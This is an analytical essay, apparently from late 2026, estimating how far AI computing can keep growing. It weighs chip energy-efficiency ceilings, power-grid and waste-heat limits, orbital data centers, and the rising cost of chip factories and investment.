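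Ho and colleagues' ceiling is for 4-bit operations, but the H100 has no 4-bit format. To compare the two, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling then becomes 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule at its full 700 watts, so the ceiling is 207 times higher. Ho and colleagues give even odds that progress stops before efficiency improves by that factor. In a summary of the work for Epoch AI, they describe the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

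### The gap in late 2026

The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips are more efficient, though by less than their advertised speeds suggest. Nvidia rates its current chip, Rubin, at 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, or 50 × 10^15 when the chip can skip many zeros. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts at full speed (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026), so the lower rating works out at 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. AMD lists 40.3 × 10^15 operations a second for its rival MI455X but doesn't give the chip's power draw. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts the draw above 2,000 watts, so the chip probably performs somewhat fewer than 2 × 10^13 operations per joule. Microsoft's smaller Maia 200 performs at least 1.1 × 10^13, based on figures from heise online's *Microsoft Azure*.

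The table compares Rubin with the ceiling at each precision, using the square rule to convert the ceiling.

| Format | Rubin, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310-fold |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150-fold |
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170-fold |

A whole data center is less energy-efficient than its chips. Less than half its power reaches them, as Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Epoch AI has put the chips' share at about 40%, so eliminating every other use of power would be a one-time gain in efficiency of about 2.5 times.

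#### When the room would run out

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 16 years (ln 200 / ln 1.4), or until around 2038, counting from the H100. A standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude in the size of the gain would move that date by about five years in either direction.

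Progress since 2022 suggests a somewhat later date. At 40% a year, efficiency would have risen 3.8-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic it rose only 1.2-fold, partly because Nvidia chose to double the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. The 8-bit figures are a fairer test. The H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, and Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is 2.7 times the H100's, a gain of 28% a year. Developers who also moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gained 5.4-fold, which is ahead of the trend, but the twofold gain from that move can't be repeated if formats stop shrinking at 4 bits.

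If energy efficiency grew 40% a year, Rubin's 150-fold gap at 8-bit precision would close by about 2042. At 28% a year, it would close by about 2047. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview with entries up to September 2026, still gives the trend as roughly 40%.

Transistors will contribute little to this growth in efficiency. On imec's roadmap, transistor density rises 3.25-fold by about 2038, so lengths shrink by a factor of about 1.8. At a nearly fixed voltage, the energy of a switching cycle should fall by about the same factor. Efficiency growth of 40% a year would amount to a 57-fold gain over those 12 years, so more than 30-fold would have to come from better chip designs, shorter data paths and narrower numbers. If those improvements fall short, efficiency will grow more slowly and reach the same ceiling later.

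### Why another estimate leaves only tenfold

In their 2023 talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories and Alexander Edwards of the University of Texas at Dallas gave a much less hopeful estimate, putting conventional CMOS only about a factor of ten from its limit. They considered the energy of a logic signal, which is stored in the charge on a gate's output wire and everything the wire drives.

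As the previous section described, a transistor leaks some current even when it is off. To make the current r times as large when it is on, the voltage must be at least (kT/q) × ln r, so each electron in the channel needs at least kT × ln r of energy. A modern transistor has up to four channels, an inverter has two transistors, and the output wire and the inputs it feeds store another 30 to 40 times as much energy as the channels. A signal can therefore carry a lot of energy even when the channels that control it are close to the energy level at which thermal noise disturbs them.

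An industry roadmap from 2022 showed signal energy leveling off around 2030 at about 0.2 femtojoules, roughly half its value at the time of the talk. This is still about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. But Frank and Edwards judged that only a further fourfold reduction or so would bring the channels into the range of thermal noise, making the total reduction about eightfold. They put the total gain at 2- to 12-fold, depending on how far engineers can lower the voltage.

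They also showed how slow gains in energy efficiency would limit denser chips. The same roadmap projected up to 14.6 times as much computing per square millimeter by 2037, but only twice the energy efficiency. A chip the size of an H100 would then give off about 5,600 watts of heat instead of 700. To keep its heat constant, designers would have to cut the clock rate from 3.18 billion cycles a second to 440 million.

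The talk made a case for reversible computing, which Frank's group develops, and that case is stronger if ordinary chips are near their limit. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, but part of the gap arises because Frank and Edwards left out savings from using fewer signals per operation. Such savings have been large. They found that Frontier, a leading supercomputer of 2022, performed about 42,000 times as many operations per joule as ASCI Red, its counterpart of 1997. Better devices accounted for a factor of 200, and better design for another 208. If devices can still improve tenfold, and designers can also remove the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100, the total gain would be 100-fold, about half their central estimate.

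### How well the 200-fold estimate holds up

Several assumptions behind the figure of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule are generous. They affect the result by very different amounts.

**Four-bit numbers.** AI developers already store numbers in fewer than four bits, but calculating with so few bits is harder. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin feature that stores each of a model's learned numbers as a 3-bit code. The code selects one of eight values from a small table shared by 512 numbers, and the chip multiplies with that value in 8-bit arithmetic. This saves energy on moving data from memory, but not on multiplication. If models need 8-bit arithmetic to stay accurate, the ceiling falls by a factor of four under the square rule. The energy model behind this ceiling also covers only multiplication, but an AI chip must then add each product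 to a running total, which it keeps at higher precision.

**The H100 estimate assumes that energy use grows with the square of precision.** This rule comes from long multiplication, which takes 16 one-bit products for two 4-bit numbers and 256 for two 16-bit numbers. But the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. Real chips fall between these two cases. Rubin performs 8.75 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and the MI455X about 8 times as many, while the square rule predicts 16 times as many. If energy use grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the H100 would be about 800-fold short of the ceiling instead of 207-fold. This uncertainty matters less for newer chips, which can be compared with the ceiling directly at 4 bits.

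The model's shortest wires and lowest voltage are both doubtful. The shortest wires are 12.5 nanometers long, on a chip with a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometers. imec plans a pitch of 39 nanometers for about 2038, and tunneling makes gates of a few nanometers very leaky. At the lowest voltage, 0.1 volts, a transistor carries at most 46 times as much current when it is on as when it is off. Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the model because modern transistors leak very little, but they noted that this works only if the voltage stays high enough.

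Putting roadmap values into the wiring term shows how much depends on these assumptions. With today's capacitance, wires 190 nanometers long, 0.6 volts and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone use

2 × 10^-10 × 1.9 × 10^-7 × 300 × 0.6² ≈ 4.1 × 10^-15 joules

That allows 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, which is only 16 times as many as Rubin performs and not far from the limit Frank and Edwards expect.

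The model includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit but leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from main memory. Ho and colleagues put that energy at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 for a 4-bit number. At the estimated ceiling, an operation uses 0.0002 picojoules, so a chip would have to use each number it fetched in more than 90,000 operations before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetch. A chatbot serving one user performs about two operations per number fetched. Even if packaging memory close to the processor cuts the energy of moving a bit tenfold, as imec hopes, memory would account for most of the energy use long before the arithmetic reached its limit.

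Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues excluded optical links and carbon nanotubes, either of which could reduce the energy used by wiring in a machine that still counts as conventional. Both remain possible, but the roadmaps are better evidence of what factories will build in the next 15 years, so a gain of 10- to 100-fold over today's chips looks more likely than one of 200-fold or more.

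### The ceiling for any logic that erases bits

The Landauer limit gives a broader ceiling because it applies to any switch that erases bits, including one that might avoid the energy used by CMOS wiring. Forethought estimates this ceiling by counting the bits each operation erases. Multiplying or adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, erasing 8. With a small allowance for intermediate steps, Forethought rounds this to 10 erasures per operation. At about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the ceiling for 8-bit operations is 3 × 10^19 per joule.

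Ten erasures is a very low count. A plain multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers starts with 64 AND gates, each of which turns two bits into one, and its adders discard more. Erasing only 10 bits in total would require reversible logic, in which the circuit undoes its intermediate results instead of erasing them. An ordinary circuit might erase a hundred bits or more, which would lower the ceiling to about 3 × 10^18. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) similarly notes that each 16-bit or 64-bit FLOP involves many single-bit operations, so the Landauer limit is much lower in FLOPs per joule than in bit operations per joule.

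The table gives all the estimates in 8-bit operations per joule. The row for reliable switches assumes 120 switches per operation (four times the 30 in the 4-bit multiplier), at 0.4 attojoules each.

| What limits the chip | 8-bit operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin in 2026 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Wires, at roadmap values | 6 × 10^13 | 8 |
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 |
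| Reliable switches, with free wiring | 2 × 10^16 | 2,700 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |

(The wires leave room for a factor of 8 here and 16 at 4 bits because Rubin gains only a factor of two from halving its numbers, while the square rule assumes four.)

People have misread limits like these in both directions, and Markov's review collects examples. Printing with 193-nanometer ultraviolet light seemed to rule out features smaller than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers kept using that light down to the 14-nanometer node by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right, and later by printing a layer in several exposures. The limit on the size of a focused spot was correct, but the conclusion about transistors assumed that the mask had to look like the finished pattern.

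The semiconductor industry has also been too optimistic. It once forecast that processors would run at 10 billion cycles a second by the 45-nanometer node, but they reached only 3 to 4 billion. No law of physics ruled out the higher speed, but the forecast relied on solutions that engineers had not yet developed. Other calculations, based on fundamental physical constants, suggested that Moore's law could continue for another 150 or even 600 years. Markov considers them too loose to be informative about practical computers, and notes that the industry's own estimate at the time was 10 to 20 years.

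The 4-million-fold gap to the Landauer limit shows that thermodynamics would permit a far more efficient machine, but it too can be misread as showing that someone could build one from transistors and wires. The 200-fold estimate is more like the optical limit on printing because it depends on how engineers build chips today, and a new way of wiring or storing data could raise it.

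## Can the Earth power and cool two centuries of growth in computing?

Developers who can't get enough extra computing from each joule can use more energy. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers could draw about 30 gigawatts (GW), according to Epoch AI, which is about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

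The largest sites are growing fastest. Since mid-2024, the record for the power of one site's computing equipment has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Computing per watt therefore rose 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for the chips themselves, and the rest of the growth came from drawing more power. In November 2026 the largest AI data center was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A Meta site due in early 2028 will have a power capacity of 1.7 GW, roughly the peak demand of Seattle.

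The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose energy statistics governments rely on. That was 1.7% of the world's consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers' electricity use rose by 17% during the year, while use by AI-focused centers rose by 50%. It projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November 2026 the agency had raised this projection to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

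Forecasts for AI alone differ much more. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put growth in AI's energy demand at 60% a year, or tenfold over the same period. Ostrovsky says data centers' power requirements are doubling every year and calculates that AI centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. Much of the difference depends on how quickly the electricity industry can respond.

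### What limits growth now

In the United States, the immediate problem is connecting to the grid, not finding fuel. Before approving a connection for a new data center or power plant, the grid's operator must study how it would change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that the median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Demand that doubles every year would grow 24-fold during a 55-month wait.

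Equipment is scarce too. Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and buildings, used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the research institute NYU DRI. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Developers must also get permits, often against local opposition. Even so, the number of planned projects keeps growing. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites the IEA's count of 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, comparable to Great Britain's electricity demand.

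Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site. This is difficult because AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, and a site without a grid connection cannot draw on the grid when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030 but, because turbines are in short supply, doubts that this route is faster on a large scale. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

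### Epoch AI's case that power is a smaller obstacle

Epoch AI's researchers think people exaggerate these difficulties, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A company that can afford the chips can also pay well above the usual price for power, so it can use sources that other customers would find too expensive. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. Solar panels with batteries are another option, though today's batteries run down after a few hours.

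A cheaper option is to use existing power plants better. Utilities build enough of them to meet demand during the few peak hours of the year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 GW of demand if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of 22 hours at full power, by partly shutting down during peaks. Training a leading model could require 10 GW by 2030, more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest power plant in the United States generates, but developers could divide the work among several sites linked by optical fiber. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

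Ostrovsky also notes that American electricity generation stagnated for decades mainly because demand did. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly flat, which would be odd if the country had been unable to build more. This is a good reply to the claim that the United States has lost the ability to expand its grid, but it doesn't show that the grid can expand as fast as AI companies want. The fast methods also have drawbacks. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines, which reportedly had no pollution controls. Flexible demand is still mostly a proposal, since few data centers yet shut down on request.

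Bottlenecks probably make the fastest growth before 2030 unlikely, as the IEA says, but probably won't stop growth, as Epoch AI says. Manufacturers can build more turbine and transformer factories, and governments can speed up permits. Each takes a decade or so at most, which is short compared with two centuries.

### What compound growth does to a planet

Over longer periods the rate of growth matters far more than the starting point. People use energy of all kinds, including fuel for vehicles and heating, at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 × 10^12 watts. If AI's 30 GW doubled every year, it would reach that total in

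log₂(20 × 10^12 / 30 × 10^9) = log₂ 667 ≈ 9.4 years

or around 2035. The next landmark is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square meter on a disc as wide as the planet, with an area of 1.28 × 10^14 square meters. This comes to 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of it, which leaves 1.2 × 10^17. Yearly doubling would get there in

log₂(1.2 × 10^17 / 3 × 10^10) = log₂(4 × 10^6) ≈ 22 years

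Even large errors in these figures would make little difference. A limit ten times as high would postpone the date by 3.3 years. If computing doubles every year, instead of power, better chips would add another three to seven years, because conventional designs probably have a 10- to 100-fold gain in operations per joule left.

If AI's power use grew by only 2.3% a year, it would rise about tenfold in one century and 94-fold in two, reaching 2.8 TW. That is about a seventh of the power people use for everything today, and utilities could supply it with existing technology.

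### Waste heat

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat. Getting that heat out of the building is a growing engineering problem. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw, at its peak, as much power as 65 households. Liquid flowing through metal plates carries the heat away from the chips, and a second stream of water releases it outdoors. But cooling only moves the heat elsewhere on Earth. Heat leaves the planet only as infrared radiation, and the Earth radiates more only if it gets warmer.

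The amount of warming follows from the law that a body's radiation grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). If nothing else changed, each degree of warming would increase its radiation by

4 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 255³ ≈ 3.8 watts per square meter

In practice, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat, and other feedbacks add to the effect. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, so each degree of warming takes only 1.3 watts per square meter. Over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square meters, that is about 650 TW, some 30 times all present energy use. Uncertainty about feedbacks makes the likely range roughly 500 to 800 TW.

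Heat from today's 20 TW warms the world by only about 0.03 °C, far less than greenhouse gases do. At 65 TW the warming would be 0.1 °C, a reasonable threshold for when waste heat begins to matter for the climate. Local problems would start much earlier. A one-gigawatt site covering a square kilometer gives off 1,000 watts per square meter, several times the average sunlight falling on the same ground.

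This limit applies to every energy source that adds heat to the Earth. Fusion would provide almost unlimited fuel and emit no carbon dioxide, but a fusion plant's output would still end up as heat. If the plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity, as a good steam turbine does, it would release another 1.5 watts of heat at the plant for every watt of electricity it delivered. Only 260 TW of the 650 TW would then be electricity.

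Ground-based solar power is a partial exception because most of the sunlight a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. The added heat depends on what the panels cover, and over dark ocean they add hardly any. Bright desert sand might reflect 35% of the sunlight and a dark panel only 10%. Where sunlight averages 250 watts per square meter over day and night, each square meter of panel absorbs about 60 watts more than the sand and delivers about 50 watts of electricity. Desert solar power therefore adds about 1.2 watts of heat for every watt delivered, roughly half the fusion plant's 2.5.

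Covering 1% of Earth's land with solar panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity is at least imaginable. In sunny places, those panels would yield about 75 TW, or 2,500 times the capacity of AI data centers in 2025. Forethought estimates that Earth-based solar could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, to 6 × 10^16 watts, which is half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Panels of the same efficiency could not supply that much even if they covered every continent and ocean.

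### Computing in orbit

Data centers in space would avoid the limits on land and heat. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in almost constant sunlight, at more than five times the average intensity of a sunny site on the ground. Panels that convert a fifth of that sunlight to electricity would produce about 270 watts per square meter, so a gigawatt would take 3.7 square kilometers of panels. The satellites would send little to Earth except data, and most of their heat would go into space.

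There is no air or water in space to carry heat away, so a satellite must radiate all of it. A flat radiator at 50 °C that emits 90% as well as a perfect radiator, from both sides, sheds

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 323⁴ ≈ 1,100 watts per square meter

Radiating a gigawatt of heat would therefore require about 0.9 square kilometers of radiator, a quarter of the area of the solar panels. Real radiators would have to be somewhat larger because they also absorb some heat from the Earth and the sun. Cooling in orbit is possible, but the radiators, pumps and coolant add mass, which raises the cost of launch.

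Several companies are working on data centers in orbit. Starcloud, a start-up, put a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centers.

Splitting Infinity's newsletter essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* objects on economic grounds that an orbital data center needs solar panels, radiators and chips just as one on the ground does, plus a launch at about $3,000 per kilogram. Energy makes up only 5 to 10% of a data center's cost, so even free electricity would save no more than that. The essay estimates that launch would have to cost $35 per kilogram to break even with solar power on the ground, while optimistic promises for SpaceX's Starship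 rocket are around $100.

The break-even price is uncertain because it depends on how much a satellite weighs. If a complete satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, which is optimistic, launch at $3,000 per kilogram costs $30,000 per kilowatt. Supplying a kilowatt on the ground for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500, so launch alone costs nearly nine times as much as the electricity it replaces. At $100 per kilogram, launch would cost $1,000 per kilowatt, less than the electricity, but the operator would still have to buy the solar panels and couldn't easily repair anything. In its study for Suncatcher, Google estimated that launch would cost about as much as a ground data center's energy at around $200 per kilogram, and that rockets might reach that price by the mid-2030s.

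Putting data centers in orbit is therefore a poor way to save money at today's launch prices. It could become attractive sooner if permits and grid connections on the ground stay slow, because satellites don't need power from a utility. Splitting Infinity says orbit might make sense once data centers have used up the cheap land and resources on Earth, but that demand is unlikely ever to grow that large. One terawatt of satellites, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, would weigh 10 million tonnes. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes and each satellite lasted five years, maintaining that capacity would take about 55 launches a day.

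### Which rates of growth fit

The table shows how many years AI's power use could grow from 30 GW, at different constant rates, before reaching each of four limits. The last limit is the sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

| Growth in power per year | All human energy use today (20 TW) | 1 °C of waste heat (650 TW) | All sunlight the Earth absorbs | The sun's entire output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
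| 100% | 9 | 14 | 22 | 53 |
| 60% | 14 | 21 | 32 | 79 |
| 25% | 29 | 45 | 68 | 166 |
| 10% | 68 | 105 | 160 | 389 |
| 5% | 133 | 205 | 312 | 760 |
| 2.3% | 286 | 439 | 669 | 1,631 |

Yearly doubling could last until the late 2030s at most, and factories and grids will almost certainly slow it before then. If the IEA's slower rate of 25% a year continued after 2030, waste heat would cause a degree of warming by about 2070. At 10% a year, this would happen around 2130.

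AI's power use can grow by at most about 5% a year if growth is to last the full 200 years on Earth, and at 5% AI alone would still add 1 °C of warming. Limiting that warming to 0.1 °C would allow growth of just under 4% a year, enough for power use to rise about 2,000-fold. Solar panels over dark surfaces could raise these rates a little.

Moving computing into space would raise these limits further, but if its power use grew 20% a year, it would still need the sun's entire output after two centuries.

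## Can the world keep paying for better and more numerous chips?

Growth in computing also depends on two kinds of spending. Chipmakers spend on research, new machines and new factories to make chips better. Cloud companies and AI developers spend several times as much to buy more chips and the buildings that house them.

### The cost of making chips better

The machines that print the finest chip patterns are quickly becoming more expensive. ASML's current extreme ultraviolet machine costs roughly $180 million (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*), and its High-NA successor costs $400 million (Reuters, *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools*, 2026). TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, held off on the new machine because of its price, DIGITIMES reported. It now plans to start using the High-NA machines in 2030, when its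 chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects their cost to suit mass production (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026, an account of the company's October earnings call).

Factories have also become more expensive. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the N5 node and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2. Manufacturers used to reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment at the next node, but the newest transistors make much of it obsolete, which explains part of the increase. N5 entered mass production in 2020 and N2 in 2025, so the cost rose by about 13% a year. At that rate, a single factory would cost $11 trillion in 2075, or about 2% of world output if the economy grows by 3% a year.

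Chipmakers pass these costs on to customers in the price of a wafer. The table's figures for nodes down to 3 nm come from SemiMedia (2025), and the A16 figure is a rumor reported by Tom's Hardware in *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*.

| Node | Price of one wafer |
|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | $2,000 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 (another estimate: $25,000–27,000) |
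| 2 nm | $30,000 |
| A16 | up to $45,000 |

TrendForce cites supply-chain sources for the higher 3 nm estimate, which would make the step to 2 nm a price rise of 10 to 20% instead of 50%. Prices also overstate costs. TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7% in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so $30,000 of sales cost it about $9,700 to produce.

For most of the industry's history, each new node made transistors cheaper. Bajarin estimates from a cost model that this trend has reversed, and that a billion transistors on a large AI chip, which cost about $5.40 to make at N5, will cost around $11 at A16. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures.

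Higher transistor costs matter less for AI chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses a variant of N5, so by this model its processor costs about $430 to make, at $5.40 per billion transistors. The finished product sells for about $30,000, most of which pays for memory, packaging, chip design and profit. Doubling the cost of the transistors would raise the price by less than 2%. Makers of cheaper products are less able to absorb such an increase. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large enough to absorb the higher cost, and that without it the newest nodes would have advanced much more slowly.

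For now, the AI industry can clearly afford more and better chips. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to $60–64 billion, and it kept that budget in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is a little over a third of the company's expected sales for the year. One new factory costs less than TSMC's second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion.

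#### The research behind each doubling

Better chips require new ideas as well as factories, and those ideas are taking more research to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it took to keep Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014. It adds up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, then divides by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold while chip density kept doubling every two years, so each researcher in 2014 achieved about 1/18 as much as in 1971.

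The measured increase in research depends on whose research counts. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each company's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was eightfold. Under the broadest definition, it was 26-fold. Research productivity falls in each case, and any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

In the main estimate, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Another 200 years of doublings would require

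e^(0.068 × 200) ≈ 800,000

times as much research as today. If 100,000 people now do this work, that would mean 80 billion. Imec's roadmap, with density growing by roughly 10% a year, has already given up the old pace. AI systems could do much of the research themselves, which would change this calculation, but they would also need chips and electricity.

### The cost of making more of them

Most of the money goes toward more chips. TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, will invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Not all of this spending goes to AI. Part of the increase also covers higher equipment costs rather than extra computing, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

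World output is about $120 trillion a year, so these companies are investing about 0.8% of it. Epoch AI similarly put AI investment in 2026 at almost 1% of world output and 3% of American output, and found that this spending was using up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out.

The share of its output that the world can keep investing in AI depends on AI revenue. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest American cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and estimate that they will need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Revenue of that size would recover one year's spending in four years. But a company that spends the same amount every year must eventually earn at least that amount plus its running costs every year. Investing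 1% of world output in AI indefinitely therefore requires customers to spend more than 1% of world output on AI.

That looks achievable. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A share of 5% would be much harder. Wages make up roughly half of world output, so AI might earn that much if it did a tenth of all paid work at the same price. The limit is not much higher, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and power plants. In an economic model called GATE, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once, about a fifth of world output, but Epoch AI calls that result dubious.

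If spending rises from 1% to 5% of the economy, it grows fivefold, and after that it can grow only as fast as the economy. If spending grew 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030 and use up most of that fivefold increase.

### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, based a forecast on this in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The computing power of the largest training system grows because developers spend more on it and because each dollar buys more computing. Nesov's estimates are for complete systems, including networking and buildings.

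| Year | Largest training system | 16-bit operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 (projected) | – | – | $770 billion |

Computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance grew only about 1.4-fold, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible for one training system and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing can grow no faster than price-performance. At 3.55-fold a year, computing power rises 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

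ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

One reader of the essay objected that chip production and quality should keep increasing enough to give 1.56-fold growth a year, which would shorten the wait to 17 years. Another thought Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, but Nesov replied that even if 60% of a system's cost were avoidable profit, removing it would shorten the 22-year wait by only 2.8 years.

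The more serious problem is that price-performance growth of 1.4-fold a year may depend on growing budgets. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of chip density took 14% more research than the one before. If the same holds for price-performance, and research spending stops growing when chip sales do, each doubling will take 14% longer than the one before. The first would take two years, and the eleven needed for a 2,000-fold increase would take about 50 years in total. Nesov's forecast of a slowdown could therefore be too mild.

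### Construction times, and the record so far

Epoch AI gives a different reason to expect slower growth. Nobody knows how much money a much larger AI system would make, so investors prefer to scale up in steps and see the returns on each step before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer because they require more construction.

| One developer's investment in computing | What it requires | Time needed |
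|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to construction time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer construction times to delay this until about 2035.

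The predicted caution hasn't appeared yet. The largest American cloud companies increased their investment by about 70% in 2025, and TrendForce forecasts growth of 106% in 2026 for a group that also includes Chinese companies. Companies have started the next round of investment before seeing the returns on the last. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Even so, Wei told analysts that customers' demand forecasts are individually honest but inaccurate when added together, and that TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centers before it commits to new capacity.

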